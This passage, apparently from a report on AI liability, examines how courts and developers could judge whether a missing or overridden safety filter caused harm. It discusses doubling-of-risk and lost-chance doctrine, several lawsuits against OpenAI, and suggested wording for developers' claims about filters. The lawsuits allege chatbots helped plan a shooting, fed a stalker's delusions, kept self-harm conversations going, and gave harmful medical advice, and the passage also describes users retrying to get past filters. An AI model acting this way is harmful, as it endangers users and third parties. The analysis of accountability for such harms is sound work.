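When courts have only statistics, they sometimes require, as a rule of thumb, that the defendant's conduct more than doubled the risk. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied this rule in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects and the anti-nausea drug Bendectin. The rule relies on the epidemiologists' formula for the share of cases due to an exposure, (q − p)/q, which exceeds one half exactly when the risk without the filter (q) is more than twice the risk with it (p). The missing filter multiplied the risk of a harmful answer by 10 for a user who tries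 once, so the claim passes, but by only 1.28 for a user who tries up to 50 times, so the claim fails in that case.

This rule makes a known error by treating that share as the probability that the defendant's conduct contributed to the injury, because the share leaves out injuries that the conduct only made happen sooner. The filter would probably at least have delayed the harmful answer for the user who tries up to 50 times. If the injury depended on timing, for instance because the victim would soon have installed an update, that delay could have prevented it. So although a doubled risk can support a claim, a smaller increase doesn't refute it.

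Another approach is to compensate people for the chance they lost. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor negligently failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had had a 37.5% chance of survival, so on the balance of probabilities he would have died anyway. The highest court in Massachusetts nevertheless upheld an award of 37.5% of the full damages for his death.

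In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected a similar claim by three votes to two. A doctor had wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the resulting delay in treatment reduced the patient's chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. He lost because he probably would not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

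Suppose that while a filter was off, 100 people were each injured by a different user who tried up to 50 times to get a harmful answer and would have injured no one without it. Had the filter been on, we would expect it to have protected about 22 of the victims. All 100 would lose under the but-for test. If a court followed the Massachusetts approach, each would get 22% of their damages. The defendant would pay about the right total, but no victim would get the amount that a full investigation would justify, if one were possible. The Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice, so the decision doesn't establish that a court would treat a missing filter this way.

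### Lawsuits about AI safeguards

Several lawsuits against OpenAI make claims about what its safeguards did or should have done. The largest group concerns the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in 41 suits argue OpenAI should have warned police after its safety system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 without contacting police, and the shooting was in February 2026. The company says the threat didn't meet its threshold for a report.

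The automated system did flag the account, so the uncertainty is about what a warning to the police would have achieved. It would have prevented the deaths only if the police had acted on it and their action had been enough to stop an attack eight months later. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the account's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, and none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This suggests that later messages might not have revealed the plan, but it is little evidence of what the police would have done with a warning in June.

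In another case, the plaintiff argues that a safeguard would have worked if an employee hadn't reversed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes her complaint, in which she alleges that OpenAI's automated system closed her ex-boyfriend's account and a human reviewer restored it the next day. He then allegedly continued to use ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her. If this is correct, he would have lost that account had the reviewer not restored it, but he might have created a new one or used another company's model. She also claims that he couldn't otherwise have produced the reports at such "volume and speed", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Testers could check this claim about substitution by measuring how long such a report takes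 to write with and without AI.

The family of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and failed to flag his conversations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information available "broadly across public sources on the internet" (CNA, *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*, 2026). This substitution argument comes close to claiming that ChatGPT made no difference. But the availability of the information elsewhere doesn't show that the gunman would have looked for it there, or found it in time.

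The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, also sued OpenAI. Orlins, in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. If so, the monitoring resembled a shadow deployment, in which a filter records its verdicts without acting on them. We don't know what an interruption or a call to his parents would have changed. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It points out that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Those facts make it harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they don't show that a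 stronger safeguard would have made no difference.

Claims about filters that never existed are even harder to assess. RSE Magazine's *OpenAI poursuivie après le décès d'une femme épileptique* describes the case of Bowen Wan, who died after she reduced her epilepsy medication. Her parents argue that OpenAI could have prevented her death by restricting medical advice as strictly as it restricts copyrighted text. Nobody has measured how often such a filter would have worked in these conversations. It would also have had to work repeatedly, since she reportedly raised concerns 158 times about reducing the medication. A filter that missed one answer in ten would have let through about 16 of the replies to those messages.

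Courts have so far said little about causation in such cases. The plaintiffs in one suit against OpenAI allege that a murder-suicide "would not have occurred but for" the killer's relationship with ChatGPT. The judge allowed that case to continue in April 2026, but the ruling was about whether two related lawsuits could run at the same time, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. An earlier case against the chatbot company Character Technologies settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. In November 2026, OpenAI was still asking judges to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits and the Florida State suits (for the latter, see Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

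### Wording the three claims

To avoid claiming more than it knows about an incident, a developer should state what the safeguards did, give the chance of a different result and explain how it measured that chance, and report the harmful answer separately from the damage. With the numbers from our example, the three claims could read as follows.

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "The filter prevented an attack." | "The filter blocked this request. When we sent the same request to the model 1,000 times without the filter, it gave a harmful answer in 30% of the runs. We don't know whether the user got help elsewhere or would have carried out an attack." |
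| "The filter made no difference." | "The filter let this request through, and the model gave a harmful answer. Our logs show that the filter didn't affect the text or the random numbers the model received, so the user would have got the same answer without it." |
| "The filter would have prevented the attack." | "The filter was off when the user got this answer. In 1,000 tests it blocked the same request 90% of the time. A user who tried up to 50 times would still have had about a 78% chance of a harmful answer if the tries were independent." |

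The no-difference wording is suitable only if the logs support it. If the server would have drawn new random numbers without the filter, the developer should write that the model would have had a 30% chance of giving a harmful answer.

To report a total, the developer could write: "The filter blocked 10,000 requests last month. We estimate that between 2,700 and 3,300 of them would have led to harmful answers if we had switched the filter off for those requests. We have not estimated how many people were involved or how much damage the filter prevented."
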